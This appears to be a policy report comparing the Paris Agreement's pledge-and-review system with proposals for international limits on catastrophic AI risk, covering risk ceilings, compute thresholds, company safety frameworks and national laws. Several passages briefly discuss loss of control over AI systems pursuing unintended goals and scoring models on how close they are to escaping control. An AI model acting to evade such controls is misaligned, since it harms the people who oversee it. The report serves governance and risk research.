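Most of the pledges from 2015 run to 2030, so there is not yet a full record of which countries kept them. The United States promised to cut emissions 26–28% below 2005 levels by 2025, but E&E News' *The Paris Agreement at 10* reported that it would miss the target. China and India reached their 2030 targets for clean power capacity years early, but this is weak evidence of extra effort because the targets were easy.

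Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg (2022), in *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy*, asked 829 climate negotiators and scientists from more than 150 countries how likely countries were to keep their pledges. The respondents rated the boldest pledges as the most credible, and Europe's highest. This counts against the fear that governments would use a non-binding agreement to make bold promises they don't mean to keep. The quality of a country's political institutions explained more of the differences in credibility than any other factor, while the costs and benefits of cutting emissions explained very little.

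That last finding fits poorly with a simple free-rider theory, which predicts that costs and benefits matter a great deal. But a pledge can be highly credible without requiring additional effort, if existing policies will achieve it anyway. The survey partly accounts for this by also measuring ambition, but relative to a country's economic strength rather than to the temperature goal. Respondents might also rate their government highly on both credibility and ambition because they think well of it.

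The researchers promised anonymity to discourage flattering answers, but they acknowledge in Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility of national climate goals* that elites are often overconfident. Teng Fei, in a commentary posted by Tsinghua University, suggested that high ratings in poorer countries reflect optimism about climate finance. The low American rating proved justified when the United States left the agreement again. However, the rating was partly due to the survey's timing, since the researchers completed it in 2020, during Donald Trump's first term, as Inside Climate News' *Is the Paris Agreement Working?* points out.

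### Whether a shared goal changes behaviour

The Paris temperature goal is one of many ambitious, specific but nonbinding goals in environmental treaties. Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025), in *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter?*, searched nearly 700 environmental agreements for such goals and found them in 80 treaties covering eight policy areas. They then looked for costly policy changes that governments would not have made without the goals.

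The goals could have had such an effect in only two areas, acid rain in Europe and the ozone layer. Even there, they seem mainly to have encouraged governments that already wanted to act, or slightly increased the number that did. Reluctant governments changed course for other reasons, such as new science, domestic politics and outside pressure. Eight policy areas are a small sample, and Benveniste and colleagues accept that the Paris goal could be an exception, but the burden of proof should now be on those who think it is.

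The evidence on public opinion is more encouraging. In survey experiments that the OECD review describes, Tingley and Tomz asked Americans to consider scenarios in which their country had either joined the Paris Agreement or stayed out. Support for climate policies was 14–29 percentage points higher when the country had joined, but only if the policies had moderate costs. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer surveyed more than 6,000 people in the United States and China and found that other countries' failures to meet their goals didn't reduce support for international agreements. Joining a treaty might therefore make climate policy easier to pass at home, which is consistent with Hale's theory. But people give up nothing by agreeing with a policy in a survey, and the American withdrawals show that public support alone doesn't decide the outcome.

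### How much of the fall in expected warming came from the treaty

Defenders of the Paris Agreement often point out that expected warming has fallen from more than 4°C to about 2.6°C, a point also made in the failed COP31 draft. Cogswell's *What the Paris Agreement Was Built to Do* (2026) gives similar figures and credits international cooperation with making the progress possible.

The comparison makes the fall look larger than it was. The 2.6°C figure applies only if governments at least meet their pledges for 2030 and 2035. BBVA Research (2025), the research arm of a Spanish bank, quotes an estimate of just below 4°C for the policies in place when governments adopted the agreement. Current policies point to 2.7–2.8°C, so projected warming under existing policies has fallen by a little over 1°C.

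Some of that fall came from better forecasts. If analysts in 2015 overestimated the growth in coal use, correcting the mistake lowers projected warming without any government action. UNEP has acknowledged that fossil fuel use grew more slowly than forecasters expected.

The timing also gives some reason to doubt that review raised effort. Climate Action Tracker's projection for current policies has barely changed since 2021, because progress in some countries has offset setbacks in others. Almost all the improvement in the projection therefore came before the first global stocktake and the pledges for 2035. There is little sign so far that the stocktake has had an effect, though it may still have one, because new policies can take years to change projections.

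Another test of the agreement is whether emissions fell faster relative to GDP after 2015. The Royal Statistical Society's *Did the Paris Climate Agreement work?* explains how researchers used data from 1960–2015 to forecast the following years, then compared the forecasts with what happened. The University of Washington's *The Paris Agreement is working, but not well enough* (2025) reports that CO2 per unit of GDP is now falling by 3.1% a year, compared with 1.1% before the agreement. Over ten years, the faster rate would leave emissions about 18% lower than the earlier rate would for the same GDP. Total emissions still rose because the world economy grew faster than CO2 per unit of GDP fell.

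BBVA Research, by contrast, finds that greenhouse gas emissions per unit of GDP have fallen at a very stable rate for 35 years, even as climate policies have become stricter. The two studies cover different gases, which may explain part of the disagreement. Even if the faster decline is real, comparing the years before and after 2015 can't show that the treaty caused it. Solar power was getting much cheaper over the same period, helped by German subsidies and Chinese factories that predated the agreement. Nearly every country joined, so researchers also have no good comparison group.

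The OECD tried to get around this by asking people to imagine a world without the agreement. It collected 70 responses from governments and 178 from outside experts, and scored them from 0 for strong disagreement to 100 for strong agreement. For the statement that climate policies were stringent in 2024, governments averaged 70 for the real world and 41 for the imagined one. The outside experts averaged 52 and 32, and thought the agreement had done more to stop climate change from slipping down the international agenda than to raise it.

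These are informed opinions, but many respondents work on climate policy and have reason to think the treaty matters. Both groups were less confident that it had cut emissions than that it had strengthened targets, much as in the poker-chip game. The agreement probably contributed to the fall in expected warming, but there is no sound basis for estimating how much.

### Carbon prices, climate clubs and narrower treaties

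Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest a minimum carbon price as the common commitment. Each country would charge at least an agreed amount per tonne of CO2, through a tax or a market for emission permits, and could keep the revenue. Governments would negotiate one number instead of nearly 200 targets, and could compare one another's efforts more easily.

A uniform price isn't equally demanding for everyone, though. At $50 a tonne, a person who emits two tonnes a year and earns $2,500 would pay 4% of their income, while someone who emits 15 tonnes and earns $80,000 would pay 0.9%. Rich countries could compensate poorer ones, but negotiating the amount would reopen the argument over fair shares. Governments could also undermine the price by subsidising fuel. And in the United States, Congress would have to approve a carbon tax, the same obstacle that kept binding targets out of the Paris Agreement.

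The economist William Nordhaus proposed starting with a smaller "climate club" of major economies that would adopt a common carbon price and put tariffs on imports from countries outside. This deals with free riding more directly than review does, because staying out would cost money. But Barrett and Dannenberg argue in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (2019) that linking trade to climate action at best creates a coordination game, in which each country benefits from joining only if enough others join. A small club might damage its own trade without persuading anyone else to join. Tariffs also invite retaliation, and the EU's carbon border charge has already caused resentment among developing countries.

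In a Brookings article, the researchers who ran the credibility survey favour a gentler club, in which motivated governments and companies review one another's plans in depth. Members could learn a lot from these reviews, but the club would put little pressure on countries that prefer to stay out.

Barrett and Dannenberg instead prioritize separate treaties for particular gases or industries. In 2016 they pointed to talks on limiting hydrofluorocarbons (powerful greenhouse gases used in refrigeration) under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. Governments agreed on those limits in Kigali that October. Fossil fuels are much harder to handle this way because almost every part of the economy uses them. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend such treaties in addition to the Paris Agreement, since they found no evidence that pledge and review harms cooperation.

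## Setting a shared ceiling on AI risk

Climate negotiators agreed on a limit to warming, and scientists turned it into a carbon budget that governments could in principle divide. Governments could try the same steps on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). They would first set an AI risk ceiling, the maximum risk allowed from all the world's AI activity combined. They would then have to find out what drives the risk, choose a unit for it and give each state a share. Researchers and campaigners have proposed many limits, but nobody can yet measure whether the world is within any of them.

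Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. Terrorists could use them to make biological weapons, criminals could use them to attack power grids, and people could lose control of systems that pursue goals nobody intended.

### Stating the limit

Article 2 of the Paris Agreement does not specify a date, a probability or a method of measurement for its temperature goal. A limit on AI risk would need all three, plus a definition of catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Treating those two outcomes as equally bad implies that a life is worth $100,000, and the researchers acknowledge that their examples may not be equivalent.

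The limit also depends on how many kinds of accident it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the United States once had separate limits for rocket launches, of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total hardly changed, but anyone who used 30 in a million as the limit for all launch risks would be about three times too strict.

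Most proposals for a probability limit draw on aviation and nuclear power. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, gives the nuclear figures for the United States and France, and Koessler and colleagues give the other industry figures.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| US nuclear power | Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
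| US nuclear power | A large release of radioactivity | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| French nuclear power | Reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| AI, as proposed by Stuart Russell | Human extinction | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

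Russell, a computer scientist, argues that if people accept a 1 in 10 million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, the acceptable chance of extinction must be 10 to 100 times lower. But his starting figure is 1,000 times stricter than the American limit for core damage. If he had started from that limit, the acceptable chance of extinction would be 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million.

*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as saying today's AI is "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". That multiple fits a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year. If the 10% applied to the next decade, the multiple would be ten times higher.

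Some regulators become much stricter as the possible death toll rises. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills ten people, and it falls a hundredfold for every tenfold increase in deaths. Extended to a million deaths, far beyond its normal use, the rule would set a limit of one in a million billion a year. A government could therefore find a precedent in established industries for almost any ceiling it might want.

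Koessler and colleagues suggest weighing AI's risks against its benefits instead, because AI may not be comparable to any other industry. That would also be difficult, because nobody knows how to weigh a medical breakthrough against a small chance of disaster. Governments make such judgments for nuclear power and aviation, and Russell wants them to do the same for AI, according to NDTV. AI companies now mostly decide for themselves. In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) point out that research on risk management tends to focus on individual companies, although society bears their combined risk.

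### Thresholds for risk, capability and compute

A limit on the probability of harm is the most direct kind but the hardest to check. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains how a regulator might apply one. The regulator would first set a tolerance, such as a 1% chance a year of $500 million in damage. Analysts would then divide the path from an AI model to the damage into steps, and experts would estimate how much a given test score raises the probability of each step. This would produce a rule linking a score to a safeguard. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, requires a certain level of cybersecurity, and a developer that couldn't reach that level would have to stop. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such links between scores and risk are still difficult to establish.

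AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly use capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when tests show that a model can do something dangerous. These thresholds are easier to check, but they don't show how likely harm is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for quantifying its risk tolerance, because its framework referred only to "severe harm" without defining it.

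Training compute is the easiest quantity to measure. It is the number of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and the chips come from a concentrated supply chain that inspectors could monitor. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposed treaty thresholds, the highest of which is 10,000 times the lowest. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggested 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge 10²³, Robert Trager and colleagues 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI 10²⁵.

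The consequences of crossing these thresholds differ by plan. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP, such as testing models and reporting serious incidents. Under Bilge's plan, only a joint international laboratory could train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

### No thermometer and no TCRE

Climate scientists can measure how much the world has warmed and use TCRE to estimate how much warming another billion tonnes of CO2 will cause. AI researchers have no equivalent of either. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists unanswered questions about how to build and check risk models, but does not offer a complete quantitative model for any specific threat.

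The nearest substitute is expert opinion, and experts disagree widely. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. By comparison, the top of the likely range for TCRE, the warming per tonne of CO2 emitted, is a little over twice the bottom.

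*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the same question, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement is weak evidence because the models probably learned from much of the same text.

Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would lead to catastrophe within five years if governments and companies took no new precautions. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 4.7% a year. They also gave 18 of the survey's 24 risks at least a 10% chance each. Combining these figures would be a mistake, because Saeri and colleagues describe them as a summary of beliefs, not as measured frequencies, and because the categories overlap. An AI system that helped someone build a biological weapon, for example, could fall under both "dangerous capabilities"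 and "weapons and cyberattacks". Treating the 18 risks as independent would ignore this overlap and put the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 at 85% or more.

### Looking for a common unit

A common unit doesn't have to be perfect. Governments have used GWP100 for decades despite its flaws. Compute shares some of GWP100's advantages, because inspectors can count it and add it up across countries.

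Equal amounts of training compute could carry very different risks. Ten models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP each use as much compute as one trained with 10²⁵, but the single large model may be able to do dangerous things that none of the smaller ones can. GWP100, the 100-year measure used to compare greenhouse gases, at least rests on a physical effect that scientists can calculate for each gas. Nobody can do this for the risk that a given amount of compute adds, which also depends on the safeguards around a model and on who uses it.

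Compute limits also go out of date quickly. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that takes 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. After ten years, it would allow a model as capable as one that takes about 10²⁸ FLOP today. Governments still report methane using a value from 2013, but they would have to revise a compute limit far more often. Miotti and Wasil propose a review at least once a year, while other researchers favour one every couple of months.

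*Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, "around the size of ChatGPT". A government that adopted the cap now would have to ban or exempt models already in wide use. Experts disagree about whether to count compute used after a model's initial training, either to improve the model or to run it.

Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but their scores can't be added together. Two models that each score 50% on a test of biological knowledge are not equivalent to one that scores 100%. Scholefield and colleagues report the researcher Righetti's view that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Answering questions about viruses is much easier than helping a novice make one. Small changes in a test's wording can also change the score considerably.

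*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 leading models on how close each is to conditions in which people could lose control of it. Each score is the product of factors such as the model's abilities and the weakness of the controls on it. The scores could help regulators compare models, but they aren't probabilities, so governments couldn't add them up and compare the total with a ceiling.

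Many developers measure only the risk a new model adds, rather than total risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that this can let total risk rise unnoticed, because companies choose different baselines and some compare their models with rivals' latest ones. If each new model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk after ten releases can reach 2.6 times the original, even if every developer follows the rule. UNEP's restarted emissions benchmark has a similar weakness.

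### Dividing an invented ceiling

Suppose, despite all this, that governments could measure the risk. They agree to keep the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year and divide this limit equally among five states, so each may run a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year. These figures are invented.

| What happens | Each of four states | Fifth state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
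| The fifth runs a risk of 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.8 |
| The other four then cut their risk to zero | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The other four instead relax their own safeguards | 2 | 10 | 18 |

*Chances in 10,000 per year. Simple addition is accurate enough here because the probabilities are so small.*

When one state breaks the agreement, the total risk is nearly eleven times the ceiling. The other four can't bring it back under the ceiling even if they shut down all their AI projects. In the climate case, they could remove CO2 from the air to offset another state's emissions.

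A ceiling on yearly risk also differs from a carbon budget because it never runs out. Each state gets a new allowance every year, and the small risks accumulate. The chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 1% if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, and about 10% if it is 10.8 in 10,000.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a similar division within a single AI system, with separate risk allowances for data, hardware and models that add up to a total. No comparable scheme seems to exist for states. Equal shares are only one option, and governments would probably argue about how population, wealth and past conduct should affect their shares, as they have over carbon.

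### Sums and weakest links

Cutting CO2 is what economists call a summation problem, because a tonne cut anywhere counts the same. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer described a different kind of problem. He imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds one section of the sea wall. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so raising any other section doesn't help. Scott Barrett has applied this weakest-link idea to international cooperation. Eradicating smallpox, for example, depended on stopping it in the last country where it was still spreading.

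In the five-state example, the total risk is a sum, so a small cut by any state lowers it by the same amount. But the fifth state accounts for 93% of the risk, so the outcome depends almost entirely on that state. Climate change depends less on any one state, because no single country produces most of the CO2.

The AI risks most like CO2 emissions are harms that build up through widespread use, such as false information or many small cyberattacks. Each additional careless developer makes them somewhat worse. Loss of control is closer to the five-state example, because every developer of very capable systems adds some risk, but the most reckless one could account for nearly all of it.

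Misuse by terrorists can be a weakest-link problem. A group that wants help with a biological weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards, so stronger safeguards on other models won't stop it. If five states hold copies of the same dangerous model, a thief will try to steal the least secure copy. Trading shares of a ceiling works for carbon but would be harmful here, because a state that bought the right to weaker security would lower everyone's protection.

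Weakest-link problems can be easier to solve than summation problems if everybody wants the same result. Each state has reason to match the others' efforts, because a gap in its own defences would waste those efforts. Richer states also have reason to help poorer ones improve their security. But a state or company that skips safety tests may get ahead of its rivals, so the least careful one may not want to improve. Russell told Fortune (2026) that the heads of the main AI companies would each like to disarm but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would remove them.

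### When one state's risk affects another's

Adding up national risks is simplest if each state's chance of causing a catastrophe is independent of the others'. Competition makes independence unlikely. In the last row of the table, the four careful states weaken their safeguards because they see the fifth moving ahead, which raises the total from 10.8 to 18. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar danger if companies measure risk against what competitors are likely to release, because each company could justify its own recklessness by expecting the others to be reckless.

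When states share technology, adding up their individual risks can overstate the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose all five states use the same model, and their whole risk comes from one hidden flaw with a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing disaster each year. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then 1 in 50,000, not the sum of 1 in 10,000, because all five face the same event. If it happened, though, the disaster would strike all five at once.

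The sum of countries' risk estimates can also be too low. Caputo and colleagues point out that different AI systems might interact to cause harm that nobody foresaw. If two countries' automated systems set off a crisis together, neither government may have included it in its estimate. Countries mostly count emissions where they occur, but an AI model can cause harm almost anywhere, so they would also need a rule for assigning risk when a company trains a model in one country, runs it in another and sells access worldwide.

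### Useful limit or false precision

A ceiling could be useful even with very poor measurements if the risk is far above it. The 4.7% a year derived from Saeri and colleagues' survey is 470 times the invented ceiling, so even if those experts overestimated the risk a hundredfold, the true risk would still be nearly five times the ceiling. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That is about 3 in 10,000 a year, so the risk of extinction alone would be three times the ceiling. Some researchers put the risk at zero, but a government that believes either the survey or the tournament doesn't need a more exact estimate to conclude that AI needs stronger safeguards.

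Setting the number in advance also makes it harder to justify a risky project afterwards. Companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, usually without stating it. According to the International Center for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds*, regulators in radiology and food safety have used expert consensus to set temporary limits where data were scarce. The paper recommends doing the same for AI. Caputo and colleagues would add a safety margin that grows with measurement error.

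The argument against a numerical ceiling is that a figure like 1 in 50,000 looks like a measurement but is a guess. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such scores can hide uncertainty and mislead people who use them to compare different kinds of risk. A state could appear to comply by choosing optimistic experts, and others would struggle to prove them wrong. Experience wouldn't settle the argument either. The fifth state in the example runs fifty times its permitted risk, yet it would have a 90% chance of going a century without causing a catastrophe.

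This objection rules out giving each state a numerical share, because nobody could tell a state that keeps to its share from one that exceeds it fiftyfold. It is weaker against the ceiling itself, which could still guide decisions about safeguards. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use a risk limit to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds. States could likewise use a ceiling to choose minimum safeguards that all of them must apply to models above a given capability. That would suit the weakest-link risks, and it resembles the common minimum that worked best in Schmidt and Ockenfels' experiment. Inspectors can check whether a laboratory has secured its models, even if they can't measure the remaining risk.

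## Running national AI pledges under a shared ceiling

Governments can't yet divide a limit on AI risk into national shares, but the Paris Agreement went ahead without dividing the carbon budget that way. States could copy its pledge process. Each would write its own AI pledge, report on it, answer other governments' questions and strengthen the pledge later. Several writers have proposed something like this. So far, most AI pledges have come from companies, not states.

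### Three proposals modelled on the Paris Agreement

The former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio, in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), wants to combine the flexibility of climate diplomacy with the discipline of nuclear arms control. She takes voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation from the Paris Agreement. Because the United States and China distrust each other, she adds testing, limits and verification from nuclear treaties. Her agreement would define frontier models, set thresholds for extra scrutiny and require incident reporting. It would also protect models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and have independent testers examine the riskiest systems.

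The agreement Palacio proposes would also have political bodies "capable of imposing consequences" on those who ignore their commitments. The Paris Agreement has no such bodies. She doesn't explain why the United States and China would accept penalties over AI, where she thinks the stakes feel existential to both.

*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement*, an abstract hosted by the National University of Singapore's law faculty, argues that imposing goals on countries doesn't get more of them to take part, but letting them choose freely doesn't produce results. It proposes a hybrid of voluntary commitments, peer accountability and shared goals, which countries would introduce in phases, with technical help for developing nations. It concludes that separate layers of rules for different domains would be more practical than a single set for all AI.

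Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* is more cautious. It says that letting countries set their own pledges brought wide participation, but that governments promise too little and avoid criticising others for fear of exposing their own failures. It argues that the United States and China are probably less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate. It also reports that most experts who compare the two problems recommend a scientific body like the IPCC instead of a treaty. The article still favours a broad agreement, mainly as a sign that rivals can cooperate.

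### The opposite lesson from the climate talks

The policy analyst Jared Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, thinks AI negotiators should avoid the Paris model. Governments needed 21 years of climate conferences to reach an agreement whose emissions targets aren't binding. He wants them to start discussing binding, enforceable AI agreements now and to have draft text ready in case severe risks become concrete. He argues that scientific uncertainty is no reason to wait, because climate talks also began before scientists had reached a strong consensus.

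Having a draft treaty ready would save time, but it wouldn't persuade governments to ratify it. The Kyoto Protocol was binding, and the United States stayed out. Barrett (2024) and his co-authors argue that Kyoto failed because its incentives were wrong, and that governments drew the wrong lesson when they turned to voluntary targets. They instead favour narrow agreements that link obligations to trade, as the Montreal Protocol did for the ozone layer.

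AI is harder to govern than the chemicals that deplete the ozone layer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, alternative technologies and financial help for poorer countries. But AI experts disagree widely about the risk, and a company can't replace a dangerous frontier model with a harmless substitute that does the same work.

Other writers would make only the rules on extreme risks binding. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, Stauffacher (2026) models his proposal on bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for banks whose failure could endanger the whole system and left other banks to national regulators. His binding rules would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. They would apply to models that are trained with more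 than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP and also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier models. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on testing methods and incident reports and decide everything else themselves.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing to postpone the development of superintelligence, potentially for decades, until adequate safeguards exist. Scholefield and colleagues propose a middle option in which a network of national safety institutes could pause a project if the risks were unacceptable.

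In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) reject a central regime. They argue that many overlapping bodies can adapt to AI faster than one, and that if one effort fails, others can continue. This is a good argument for developing standards and tests through several organisations. It is less convincing for the worst risks, because a loose network has no authority to stop a dangerous project.

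### Existing commitments as pledge and review

The closest thing to a first round of pledges came from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks and keep them below set thresholds. According to the UK government, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in February 2025.

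Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 of the 20 companies (60%) had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. By coincidence, 58% of the Paris Agreement's parties had submitted a 2035 pledge nine months after their deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies with no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

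*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 frameworks against risk management practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all of its peers' best practices would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. Some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

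Twenty-seven governments agreed at the Seoul summit to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Such thresholds would be roughly equivalent to the Paris temperature goal. But *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) still identifies the absence of "red lines" as the global gap in AI governance.

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a newer company pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor and report to an independent board committee. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory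 requirements and that Trump called it morally binding.

In December the companies accepted deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the internal team and the auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. They "will aim" to hold the board review by the end of January, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

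Some pledges now have legal force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will also require published frameworks and will give developers 72 hours to report critical incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In the EU, developers can show they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, under which they define measurable risk tiers and give their frameworks to the AI Office.

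| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul company commitments | Voluntary pledge | No official body |
| Seoul promise by 27 governments | Voluntary pledge | No official body |
| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards |
| California's SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | The state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The state |
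| Illinois's SB 315 | Law, takes effect at the start of 2027 | The state, with independent auditors from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Law, in force | The EU's AI Office |
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | A forum and an advisory body | They have no national pledges to review |

The California law is stricter than the Paris Agreement in one way, because a company can be fined for breaking a promise it wrote itself. That also gives it a reason to promise little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, and it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

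Outside evaluators have also gained access, though the companies set the terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four evaluators, whom OpenAI can ask to delay publication.

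There is little to review at the international level. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which would be the first binding treaty on AI, had signatures from 18 countries and the EU but was not yet binding in March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The Harvard article notes that critics object to the convention's exceptions for private and military activities. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and all member states can attend the yearly meetings. Costa Rica suggested there that countries agree on comparable risk classifications and incident reports before the 2027 dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript. That would be a useful start, because governments can't compare pledges that describe risk in different terms.

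### What a national AI contribution would state

The Paris parties agreed on seven headings for the information that accompanies a climate pledge, and an AI pledge could follow the same pattern. The right-hand column describes an invented state that accepts the limit of 1 in 50,000 a year from the earlier example.

| Heading | What the state would declare | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Every company and state laboratory above a threshold, including those whose models are only for internal use | Three companies and one military laboratory training models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
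| Risk limit | The highest yearly chance of a defined catastrophe, and the test results that would stop a project | 1 in 50,000, and no release of a model that helps novices make a dangerous virus |
| Evidence | Who estimated the risk, how they did it and how far they disagree | Two independent panels, with estimates of 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 8,000 |
| Evaluation access | Who may test models, when, and what a developer may remove from their reports | Four weeks before release or internal use, with only security details removed |
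| Incident reporting | What counts as an incident, and who must hear of it by when | 72 hours to the government, 15 days to other states |
| Security | Which attackers the developer must be able to keep out, and who checks | Criminal gangs now and foreign intelligence services by 2028, with yearly mock attacks |
| Trigger for a stronger pledge | The events that require a new pledge, and the deadline | A serious incident, a failed security test or a model that passes a danger test, with a new pledge in 60 days |

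The two panels' estimates show why the pledge has to include the evidence. One panel puts the risk well within the limit, and the other at more than six times the limit. Unless the state says beforehand which estimate counts, it can choose the lower one and report success. Using the higher estimate would be safer but would give a single pessimistic panel a lot of power.

A state should also list the safeguards its developers already use, so that others can see whether the pledge requires anything new.

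The ratchet would work differently from the one for climate pledges. Suppose the state's models would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year without safeguards. To meet its limit, the state would need safeguards that prevent 98% of that risk. If new models raised the chance without safeguards to 1 in 100, the safeguards would have to prevent 99.8%. Keeping the same limit would therefore require much more effort, while a promise to keep the same safeguards would let the risk rise tenfold. Such weakening is easier to see when a pledge states its limit.

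### Few participants and difficult inspections

Only a few states host the most important AI developers, so a small group could review every pledge each year, which the Paris system can't do for 194 parties. But losing one member would weaken an AI agreement more. After the United States left the Paris Agreement, the remaining parties still produced more than four-fifths of fossil CO2 emissions. An AI agreement without the United States or China would leave out many of the most capable models.

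Kerry and colleagues note that the United States and China supported each other's UN resolutions on AI, but describe direct cooperation between the two as tentative and narrow. Stauffacher proposes basing obligations on what a model can do, so that the same rules apply to American, Chinese and European developers. Other countries would join in return for help with computing power and open models. He reports that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. These countries have little reason to endorse restrictions that look like an attempt to keep the technology from them.

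The number of participants may not stay small. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people elsewhere can copy and adapt it. Stauffacher warns that as capable models move onto smaller devices, governments will lose the central points where they could supervise those models.

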